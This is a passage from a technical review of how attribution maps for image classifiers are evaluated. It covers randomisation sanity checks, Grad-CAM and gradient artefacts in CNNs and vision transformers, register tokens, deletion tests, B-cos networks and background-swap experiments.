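To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. One picture in each pair came from a particular group of five categories, and that picture determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, the untrained network's maps highlighted both pictures, as did those of an ImageNet-trained network that had not learned the new task. Only the network trained on the pairs had maps confined to the espresso. This was true of both vanilla gradients and Guided Backprop, so Guided Backprop passed this test after failing the original one. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps and don't report overlap scores, but photographs with two objects would make a much better alignment test than photographs with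 one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different objection, which is that noise passes the test. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are the same patch in the two maps and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, which could help explain why they do so well.

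A faithful map may also stay the same when a model's layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers of a VGG-16 and found that a lake's surface and an area of grass remained unimportant. The lower layers hardly responded to these smooth areas, so no weights in the upper layers could have made them matter much. The map also shouldn't change much if the model's output hardly changes. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still correlated, because the network's skip connections carry information past that layer.

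Binder and colleagues also tested whether maps predict how the model's output changes when parts of the image are blurred. Guided Backprop clearly beat vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of the ranking from weight randomisation. This is a concern because the largest alignment studies use vanilla gradients, whose maps depend on the weights but seem to be a relatively poor guide to which regions affect the prediction.

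Other researchers have continued to use the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that doesn't modify the gradients was sensitive to random weights. It also suggests that random weights may make a network's gradients noisier, which would make the test easier for these methods to pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new type of transformer's maps changed a lot when its weights were randomised, and takes this as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions. That doesn't follow, because noisy maps would change just as much, as Binder and colleagues' argument shows.

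### Eleven networks on pet photographs and X-rays

Cedro and Chlebus provide the clearest example of accurate networks with scores near chance. They trained seven CNNs from scratch (four ResNets and three DenseNets) and started four other networks from pretrained weights: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 trained on the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, and two ViTs trained on the larger version of ImageNet. The networks ranged in size from 6.9 million to 302.8 million weights.

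All three tasks used greyscale images and had only two classes. Cedro and Chlebus measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 1 on these tasks is much easier to reach than high top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the results don't establish a trend on ImageNet.

They used five attribution methods. Besides vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, these were GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over several randomly chosen baselines, and feature permutation, which swaps a patch between images and measures how the output changes. They trained every network with three random seeds and scored 200 test images each time. The results for the pet photographs were:

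| Network | AUC | Grad-CAM, Dual-Polarity Precision | Grad-CAM, rank accuracy | Vanilla gradient, rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.181 | 0.368 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.99 | 0.174 | 0.360 | 0.341 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.181 | 0.373 | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.225 | 0.458 | 0.367 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.99 | 0.197 | 0.411 | 0.345 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.99 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.352 |
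| DenseNet-121, pretrained on X-rays | 0.85 | 0.173 | 0.357 | 0.328 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.99 | 0.191 | 0.406 | 0.351 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.99 | 0.178 | 0.368 | 0.356 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.313 | 0.343 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.158 | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Uniform map | – | 0.149 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

The chance level in the last row comes from the average mask size of 29.7%. The two ViTs classify the pets almost perfectly, but only about 31% and 32% of their Grad-CAM importance falls on the animal. These scores are hard to distinguish from a uniform map's because the chance level is approximate. The pretrained ResNet-50 has the same AUC, but its score is well above chance.

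The X-ray-pretrained DenseNet had by far the lowest AUC, and its training never properly converged. It still scored higher with Grad-CAM than both ViTs and about the same as ResNet-34.

With vanilla gradients, the gap between the ViTs and the CNNs mostly disappears. ViT-B/16 scores 0.343, in the middle of the CNNs, so its near-chance score with Grad-CAM is partly specific to that method. But the gradient scores are all fairly close to chance, and a central blob, which Cedro and Chlebus didn't test, might beat many of them because pets tend to be near the middle of the frame.

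All the networks had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the COVID-19 X-rays, but the ViTs' rank accuracies with Grad-CAM were again near chance (0.195 and 0.203, against a chance level of 0.181). The X-ray-pretrained DenseNet had the highest rank accuracy, 0.349, but a lower AUC than any other network on these X-rays.

On the collapsed-lung X-rays, AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 and rank accuracy from 0.009 to 0.033 across all methods. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the diseased area. They also acknowledge that small masks lower the scores. This affects Grad-CAM strongly because the average mask has 709 pixels, while one Grad-CAM cell in a ResNet covers 1,024. Vanilla gradients don't have this resolution limit, and the best of them reached a rank accuracy of 0.033, more than twice the chance level of 0.014.

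### Depth, pretraining and random weights

Cedro and Chlebus compared networks of different sizes within each family in 90 statistical tests, one for each combination of family, dataset, attribution method and score. The differences were significant in 42 tests, and the largest network came first in 11 of those (26%). Each family has two to four networks, so the largest would come first in 25% to 50% of the tests by chance. This suggests that extra depth brought no advantage. Most of the differences were also very small.

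Pretraining had equally inconsistent effects. Of 60 tests, 30 showed a significant difference. The pretrained network scored higher in 15 of these, and the network trained from scratch matched or beat it in the other 15. A third of all the tests involve the X-ray-pretrained DenseNet on the two datasets where it failed to converge. Excluding those tests leaves 16 significant differences, of which eight favour pretraining, seven favour training from scratch and one is a tie.

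Pretraining may still help for some combinations of network and images. On the pet photographs, all four significant differences between the two ResNet-50s favoured ImageNet pretraining, as one might expect, because ImageNet contains many photographs of pets. But on the collapsed-lung X-rays, all four significant differences favoured the DenseNet trained from scratch over the one pretrained on chest X-rays.

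Cedro and Chlebus also ran a weight-randomisation test on the pet photographs. They randomised the weights in ten randomly chosen layers of each network and measured change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so a value of 1 means the maps were uncorrelated. The change was 0.848 with vanilla gradients and 0.593 with Grad-CAM for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, compared with 0.998 and 0.904 for the ImageNet-pretrained version. Pretraining evidently made the maps depend more on the weights, even though it didn't reliably improve their alignment.

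Networks of different depths are harder to compare, because ten layers are more than half of a ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of a ResNet-101. Even so, gradients changed more in the ResNet-101 (by 0.890) than in the ResNet-18 (by 0.788).

The ViTs' Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.693 and 0.571, about as much as those of the CNNs trained from scratch. The ViTs' near-chance scores therefore can't be due to the architecture alone determining the map. Cedro and Chlebus show examples from one pretrained ResNet-50 in which rank accuracy fell after randomisation, but their main results give average scores only for trained networks. Averages for fully untrained copies of all 11 networks would allow a comparison between trained and untrained networks, at least for pets.

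### Three explanations of a score at baseline

When an accurate network scores at baseline, it may rely on context or on a small part of the object. Alternatively, the map may hardly depend on the network's weights, or it may depend on them but be too noisy to show a location. Two experiments can help to separate these possibilities:

| Explanation | Map after randomising the weights | Class score after removing the highlighted pixels |
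|---|---|---|
| The network relies on context or a small part | Changes | Falls much more than after removing random pixels |
| The map hardly depends on the weights | Stays nearly the same | May or may not fall, depending on whether the highlighted edges matter |
| The map is too noisy | Changes | Falls about as much as after removing random pixels |

If the highlighted pixels do matter, mass accuracy can show whether they are context or a small part of the object. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) notes that a classifier may need only an animal's face. A map confined to a cat's face would still have perfect mass accuracy, while a map on the sofa behind the cat would score low.

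Removing part of a photograph may lower the class score just because the result looks unlike anything in the training set, even if the missing part didn't matter. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) addresses this by first training ImageNet networks for another 30 epochs (passes through the training images) with images that have missing patches. This had at most a small effect on their accuracy on intact photographs. After this training, a fall in the class score is better evidence that the missing patch contained useful information.

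Photographs with two objects, like those Yona and Greenfeld used, help test whether a map depends on the weights, because the untrained network's map and the correct map differ on them. Randomising the weights may not change the output, as Binder and colleagues found with a ResNet-34, so this is also worth checking.

One can detect noise by making maps for several slightly altered copies of a photograph. A region that matters should stay bright while noise moves around, so averaging the maps should raise the alignment score. The amount of noise can differ between networks of the same design. *SAM* restarted its mask search from different random starting points and got more consistent maps for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. This consistency could explain part of the high alignment of adversarially trained networks, although *SAM* used a different attribution method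 from the ClickMe studies.

Some of these explanations are unlikely for the two ViTs on pet photographs. Their Grad-CAM scores can't be low because the maps highlight only a small part of the animal, since a map confined to the face would have received the maximum Dual-Polarity Precision of 0.5. The maps also depend on the weights, but they may hardly depend on the photograph. When Cedro and Chlebus shuffled all the pixels of each picture, which destroys the animal, the distance between the ViTs' old and new Grad-CAM maps rounded to 0.000, compared with between 0.026 and 0.101 for the CNNs. A map that doesn't change with the picture can't track where the animal is. This isn't conclusive, because the distance could also be tiny if the values in the ViTs' maps were tiny to begin with.

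Feature permutation, which changes the image itself, gave ViT-B/16 a rank accuracy of 0.338, the second highest of the 11 networks. This is only slightly above chance, but it is another reason to suspect that the problem lies with Grad-CAM rather than the network. The ViTs could still be using the background to some extent, since a sofa or a lawn might help predict the kind of pet. To test this directly, one could remove the animal and then the background, and compare how far the class score falls.

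## Are low transformer scores due to the model or to the attribution method?

The attribution method is at least partly responsible, though nobody appears to have measured how much of the gap it explains. *ALign Once to Explain* (2026) reports that when four attribution methods were applied to the same vision transformer, the share of importance they assigned to the correct picture in a grid of four ranged from 34% to 62%. A network's architecture also affects its attribution maps, regardless of which parts of the photograph the network uses, and this effect differs between CNNs and transformers.

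### Dots and checkerboards in the gradients of CNNs

A CNN shrinks its feature maps several times before computing the class score. Max-pooling does this by keeping only the largest response in each small block of cells. When backpropagation computes a vanilla gradient, the cell with the largest response in a 2 × 2 block receives the block's whole derivative and the other three receive zero, which turns a smooth gradient into scattered dots. Average-pooling gives each of the four cells a quarter of the derivative, so the gradient stays smooth.

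A strided convolution shrinks the feature map by moving its filter several cells at a time. Suppose a filter three cells wide moves along a row in steps of two. It covers every second cell twice and the cells in between once. If all the weights and incoming derivatives equal 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2, regardless of the image.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) used Fourier analysis to measure how much of a gradient consists of fine, high-frequency patterns. In a ResNet-50, the amount jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 behaved similarly, so the patterns come mainly from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced them.

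Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the fine patterns out of the gradients. They scored each map by adding pixels to a blank image, and removing them from the full one, in order of attributed importance. A map scores well if the probability of the class rises quickly as pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed. Filtering raised the score of vanilla gradients from 0.18 to 0.28 for ResNet-50 and from −0.01 to 0.06 for ConvNeXt, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 for a ViT. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the ViT's small gain to its smoother gradients. The fine patterns are therefore unlikely to explain low transformer scores, and if anything should lower the scores of CNNs more.

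Gradient noise could still affect the ranking of CNNs. DenseNet121, which had the best ClickMe score of the 84 networks, uses average-pooling between its blocks, whereas most ResNets use strided convolutions. Fel and colleagues still found the decline in alignment after shrinking the maps, which counts against this explanation. But Muzellec and colleagues found that the best amount of filtering differed even between ResNets, so shrinking every map by the same factor may remove more noise from some networks' gradients than from others'.

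### Patch-shaped blocks in the gradients of transformers

A standard ViT cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch, x, by the same matrix E to get the patch's list of numbers, z = Ex, and adds information about the patch's position. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels in the patch is

∂f/∂x = Eᵀ ∂f/∂z

All the pixels in a patch therefore share one vector, ∂f/∂z. The whole patch is dark if the vector's values are small, and bright with a fine texture from E if they are large. Neighbouring patches don't overlap, so the brightness can jump at their border. This explains the rectangles that Bang and colleagues saw in transformer gradients.

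The blocks spread importance past the edge of an object. If a patch contains some hull and some water, the water pixels get their derivatives from the same vector as the hull pixels, even if only the hull matters. This affects small objects more. A square object 48 pixels wide that doesn't line up with the patches touches a square of 4 × 4 patches, which is 64 pixels wide. If those patches are evenly bright, the mass accuracy is only 48² / 64² = 56%, compared with 83% for an object 160 pixels wide. The average ImageNet box would be about 134 pixels wide if it were square, so the blocks probably explain only a modest part of the low scores on ImageNet.

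### Background patches with very large activations

A ViT represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. Most ViTs also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final answer. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in some large ViTs had a norm (the square root of the sum of their squared values) roughly ten times that of the rest. These tokens mostly belonged to patches that resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

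To find out what the large tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. The classifiers recovered a token's position 22.8% of the time for large tokens and 41.7% for ordinary ones. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from large tokens and only 17.1% from ordinary ones. The large tokens had evidently lost information about their own patches and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses uninformative patches as storage.

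An attention map can be misleading because the token for one patch can hold information from other patches. If the class token takes much of its information from a sky patch's token, the map is bright on the sky, even if that information came from the aircraft. The network used that token, but the sky pixels may have had little effect on the output.

Darcet and colleagues retrained three kinds of ViT with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any image patch. The large tokens then no longer appeared among the image patches. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier on the trained network's features, and how often an algorithm called LOST used those features to find an object without labels.

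| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy, without → with registers | Objects found, without → with registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% → 84.7% | 11.7% → 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% → 78.1% | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% → 84.8% | 35.3% → 55.4% |

After retraining, two of the three networks became much better at revealing where objects are, with almost no change in accuracy. But retraining might also have changed which parts of the image they relied on.

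Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by editing networks that were already trained. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of an OpenCLIP model produced the large tokens. By moving these neurons' activity from one token to another, they could put the large tokens anywhere in the picture, even in the shape of a heart. Moving the activity to an extra token outside the picture made the attention maps cleaner, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Deleting the activity lowered accuracy by about 20%. The network needs this activity, but its location hardly matters, so a bright background patch in an attention map is poor evidence that the network relies on the background.

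It is hard to predict which models have this problem. Among DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues found large tokens only in the three biggest sizes. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) also found them in smaller models, including the small version of DeiT-III. In one DINOv2 model, they saw bright spots in the attention map on patches with normal-sized tokens, so checking token sizes can miss the problem.

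These findings concern attention maps and feature maps. A vanilla gradient should be less affected, because it traces stored information back through the earlier layers to the pixels it came from. Even so, attention rollout matched the ClickMe maps better than gradients did for the ViT that Fel and colleagues tested.

### Grad-CAM without a final spatial layer

Grad-CAM suits networks such as ResNet, which average each of their last feature maps over all positions before computing the class score. The derivative of the score is then the same at every position in a feature map, so Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the derivative.

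A standard ViT computes the score from its class token instead. Each patch affects that token through its own attention weight, so the derivatives differ from patch to patch, and averaging them discards those differences. A patch with boat-like features can then be bright on the map even if it has almost no effect on the class token. The map is also blank if it is computed from a layer after the last attention step, because the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token and all their derivatives are zero.

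Muzellec and colleagues treat Grad-CAM as inapplicable to ViTs because the method is based on convolution. But Cedro and Chlebus adapted Grad-CAM to the last block of their two ViTs, and this adaptation is a likely cause of those networks' near-chance scores.

Swin has no class token and averages its final patches, much as a ResNet does, so Grad-CAM should work better on it than on transformers with a class token. This may explain why Morrison and colleagues found that with Grad-CAM, Swin scored more than twice as high as CaiT, which has a class token, while with XRAI the two scored almost the same. A comparison of two networks can't confirm that the class token is the cause.

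### Why adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradients

A derivative shows how steeply the class score changes, which can be very different from how far it changes. Suppose the score depends on the brightness *x* of one pixel, from 0 to 1, as follows:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Suppose a model's score depends on a pixel's value x as x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, so the pixel's effect comes almost entirely from the first term. But the derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, so a gradient map would mostly show the effect of the sine term.

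*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives a general proof that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features and that perturbing the input dampens them. SmoothGrad uses this dampening effect by averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of a photograph.

Adversarial training reduces the ripple in the network itself. Ordinary training minimises the loss L, a measure of error, on each photograph. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image within a small distance ε of the photograph, which is approximately

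L(x) + ε × ‖∇L(x)‖

where ‖∇L(x)‖ is the length of the gradient. The network thus pays a penalty for a large gradient, and keeps its sensitivity to a fine pixel pattern only if the pattern reduces errors enough to make up for it. Its gradient maps can become cleaner even if it relies on the same part of the photograph as before.

Adversarial training may also change which features the network relies on. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites earlier suggestions that adversarial training suppresses irrelevant features and makes explanations sparser and more stable. A gradient-based alignment score would rise whether the features changed or the gradients only became smoother, so it partly measures smoothness.

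This affects how to read the 2025 ClickMe comparison, in which an adversarially trained network scored highest. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so these networks tend to have moderate accuracy. Their cleaner gradients could therefore be part of the reason that scores peak at moderate accuracy and fall as accuracy rises further. Linsley and colleagues used smoothed gradients, which should reduce this advantage but may not remove it.

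### Do gradients mark the features a network uses?

Noise would be less of a concern if the pixels with the largest gradients were still the ones that mattered most. Shah and colleagues tested whether they are by training a network and ranking the pixels of every image by gradient size. They then made two versions of the dataset, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only an equal number of bottom-ranked pixels, and trained a new network of the same design on each. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

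For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, Shah and colleagues found that when they kept less than 40% of the pixels, a network trained on the bottom-ranked pixels was more accurate than one trained on the top-ranked pixels. For adversarially trained ResNets, the top-ranked pixels were more useful, and their advantage grew with the size of the image changes the networks had learned to withstand.

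One weakness of this test is that the new network can learn from the shape of the mask. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a boat, the remaining pixels still reveal the boat. In a more controlled experiment that avoids this problem, Shah and colleagues joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a block of equal size showing a meaningless square pattern, with the digit placed randomly at the top or bottom. Their networks classified 99.99% of these pictures correctly and gave the same answer on almost all of them when the meaningless block was blank. The networks therefore didn't rely on that block, but the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted it along with the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

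Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one picture also marks places where useful features appear in other pictures. An ordinary network has to detect a digit in either block, so a small change in either can affect its score. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the top block. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, the gradient can be equally large at every position where the signal might appear and zero at positions where it never does.

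If ImageNet networks have the same problem, a network that relies entirely on the boat could have large gradients in the positions where boats appear in other photographs, most often near the centre. This would lower its alignment score and give its maps a centre bias of their own. The experiment used two classes and two possible positions, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to ImageNet networks. But it shows that a gradient can highlight a region that the network does not use.

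### Testing whether attribution maps are correct

Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth developed a deletion test in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* to compare how faithful the attribution maps of different networks are. They divide each photograph into 16 patches, blank out one at a time, and record how far the raw class score falls. They then sum the attribution in each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the score drops. A random map scores about 0.

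Hesse and colleagues first train each network further on photographs with a randomly placed patch missing, so that the patch's position reveals nothing about the class. Rank correlation also doesn't depend on how confident a network is, unlike scores from tests that remove more and more pixels, such as the one Muzellec and colleagues used. Those scores are therefore suitable for comparing attribution methods on one network but not for comparing networks.

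The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50, along with two networks that produce their own maps by design.

| Map | Score with the further training | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, blank baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the image) | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Vanilla gradient, magnitudes | 0.127 | 0.183 |
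| B-cos ResNet-50, its own map | 0.314 | – |
| BagNet33, its own map | 0.797 | – |

Even the best method for an ordinary ResNet-50 ranks the patches only slightly better than chance. Vanilla gradients, which the largest alignment studies rely on, score about half as high as Grad-CAM. Using only the magnitudes of the attributions halved the score of the best Integrated Gradients version, to 0.125, partly because the test also depends on direction. A patch whose removal raises the network's score should rank last, even if the network relies on it heavily.

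Smoothing also didn't help. Averaging over noisy copies lowered the score of Integrated Gradients with a blank baseline from 0.196 to 0.049, though Muzellec and colleagues, using a different test, found SmoothGrad slightly better than the vanilla gradient. A smoother map may look more like a human importance map without more accurately showing what the network uses, so a high score for smoothed gradients needs independent support.

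Network design also affected the scores. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets got deeper, from 18 to 152 layers, and most methods also scored lower on a wider ResNet-50. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activity inside a network during training, raised the scores. The best score any method achieved tended to be lower on networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

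This is a serious problem for studies that relate alignment to accuracy. If maps become less faithful as networks become more accurate, alignment scores could fall even if all the networks relied on the same regions. Unfaithful maps could also explain the low transformer scores.

However, the deletion test may give accurate networks' maps lower scores than they deserve. Suppose a network can recognise a speedboat from either the bow or the stern. Removing one of them hardly lowers the network's speedboat score, although the network uses both, so even a good map would do poorly on the test. BagNet33 has an advantage here because it adds up separate evidence from small patches, which is almost exactly what the test assumes. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that testing one patch at a time is a simplification. Their results are good evidence that some networks' maps are easier to interpret than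 others, but weaker evidence that the maps of deep networks are wrong.

### Alignment that changes while accuracy stays the same

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that an alignment score can easily change without a loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned two versions of a DenseNet-121 that detects disease in chest X-rays. They penalized one version when its Grad-CAM map differed from the area that radiologists had outlined, and the other when its map differed from the region outside it. The hit rate below is the pointing-game score for the outlined area.

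| Condition | Version | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the area | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from the area | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened centre of the chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Trained towards the area | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from the area | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For the widened chest, two versions of the network with the same AUC had hit rates of 93% and zero. They may have relied on different parts of the X-ray, or the training may have changed the maps more than it changed how the network made its decisions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so Baniecki and colleagues treat an alignment score as a property of a network and an attribution method together.

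They also compared a DenseNet, a ViT and a Swin using four other attribution methods, including vanilla gradients. The gap in scores between the versions trained towards the area and those trained away from it was larger on average for the transformers than for the DenseNet. Training may therefore shift transformer scores more easily, at least on X-rays.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks come with a built-in attribution map. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w* and adds up the results. A B-cos unit scales this sum down when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

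output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

Here *w* has length 1, and B is a number greater than 1. With B = 2, an input that matches the weights exactly keeps its full output, and an input with a cosine of 0.5 keeps half, so training favours weights that resemble the patterns they detect. For any one photograph, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, f(x) = W(x)x. Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in that matrix, and the contributions add up to the class score.

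*ALign Once to Explain* describes how to make B-cos versions of existing ViTs by training them, without labels, to reproduce the original network's features. The test of their attribution maps uses a 2 × 2 grid of photographs from four different classes and measures the share of a class's positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph. The score expected by chance is 25%. AttnLRP, in the table, is layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention.

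| Original network | Top-1 accuracy, original / B-cos | Original, Integrated Gradients | Original, AttnLRP | B-cos version, its own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 81.2% / 81.1% | 43.1% | 55.8% | 82.5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | 78.6% / 77.7% | 32.8% | 52.9% | 79.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 84.4% / 84.0% | 36.2% | 62.0% | 82.7% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 86.9% / 86.6% | 38.4% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
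| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 84.2% / 83.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% | 81.0% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 87.2% / 87.1% | 38.0% | 48.0% | 78.2% |

A transformer can evidently be accurate and still have attribution maps that point to the right photograph. Scores also don't change consistently with accuracy. With AttnLRP, the larger and more accurate DINOv3 models score higher, but the larger SigLIP2 model scores lower than the smaller one. The B-cos scores hardly change with model size.

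The grid test is easier than the tests on object regions, because importance anywhere in the speedboat's photograph counts as correct, even on the water around the boat. A B-cos version is also a new network, which may rely on different pixels to reproduce the original's features. Integrated Gradients and two attention-based methods scored up to about 30% higher on B-cos versions than on the originals, so the improvement isn't only due to the built-in map. A low score can therefore result from a network being harder to explain, rather than from the regions it relies on.

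### Which comparisons are sound?

The safest comparison uses one attribution method on networks of the same family, with similar depth and input resolution and the same kind of training. Noise and blocks then affect both maps in much the same way. The two RegNets that Bang and colleagues scored with Grad-CAM nearly meet these conditions. Comparing them with ConvNeXt-Tiny is also reasonable, because all three networks average their final feature maps, the step that matters most for Grad-CAM. The three networks would be harder to compare with vanilla gradients, which also depend on how the earlier layers shrink the image.

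Comparing a CNN with a ViT using a single attribution method is unsound, whichever scores higher. Fel and colleagues' ViT may rely less than DenseNet121 on the regions people find important, but its lower ClickMe score could also arise because its gradients poorly reflect what it uses. Gradient comparisons between adversarially trained and ordinary networks have the same weakness.

A difference between model families is more convincing if several attribution methods with different weaknesses agree on it. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all depend on the same derivatives, so agreement among them adds little. Agreement between gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that hides parts of the image would be stronger evidence. Cedro and Chlebus did not find such agreement for their ViTs, which scored near chance with Grad-CAM but not unusually low with gradients or feature permutation.

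A trend across hundreds of networks doesn't remove these problems, because depth, architecture and training method all change along with accuracy. Researchers could reduce them by using the deletion test to make the maps. They would hide each patch in turn, record how far the class score falls, and compare those falls with a human importance map. The procedure is the same for a CNN and a ViT and needs no gradients. With only 16 patches, the maps would be coarse and would miss features that the network can replace with others, but a low score would be much harder to blame on the architecture.

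## Do tests without attribution maps agree?

The tests agree only in part. When researchers replace the background of a photograph, networks with higher top-1 accuracy tend to be misled less often, so more accurate networks seem to rely more on the object. But higher accuracy brings little or no benefit on tests of other kinds of human likeness, such as picking the odd one out of three pictures.

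### Swapping the background

A network that recognises speedboats by the water should make more mistakes if someone pastes the boat onto a lawn. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on ImageNet photographs. They grouped 370 ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and fish, so random guessing would score 11%. A program then cut out each object along its outline and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. To remove the original object from that background, they covered its bounding box with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene.

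In one set of test images, the new background comes from the same class, so a beetle might sit on the leaf where a butterfly had been. In the other set, it comes from a random class, so the beetle might be underwater. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

Both sets contain pasted objects with rough edges, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes much of the effect of the editing. These are the results for five networks trained on ImageNet:

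| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| Most accurate network | 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |

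The gap falls from 13.6 percentage points for the least accurate network to 7.8 for the most accurate, but not steadily. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap, although two networks are more accurate. Its gap is half that of EfficientNet-B0, which has almost the same top-1 accuracy. With about 4,000 test images, chance could explain a difference of one or two points between gaps, but not one of six.

A second set of networks gives better evidence because they differed in design, but Xiao and colleagues trained them all on the same photographs from the nine classes. As accuracy on unaltered images rose from 86.7% to 97.6%, the gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points, with only one small reversal. Better designs therefore do seem to reduce dependence on the background.

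The same experiment also shows that accuracy doesn't determine the gap. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was right on 96.3% of the unaltered images and had a gap of 14.3 points, while the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet was right on 96.2% and had a gap of 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the difference. Training with narrower categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and training on more images had no noticeable effect, and they leave the rest unexplained.

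### Better use of the object and of the background

The last column of the table shows how often the networks named the right class from the background alone. The two networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy did this best, and accuracy on background-only images generally rose with ImageNet accuracy across the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested. More accurate networks therefore extract more information from backgrounds, even though wrong backgrounds mislead them less.

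Both can be true if evidence from the object grows faster than evidence from the background. Suppose the object adds 2 points to a network's score for "bird" and the background adds 3 to its score for "insect", so the network predicts "insect". In a better network, the object adds 6 points and the background adds 4, so it predicts "bird" even though the background affects its scores more than it affected the first network's. A small gap means that the object usually outweighs the background. It is therefore compatible with an attribution map that highlights some of the background, and with the recordings from monkeys discussed earlier, in which the best-fitting units of accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

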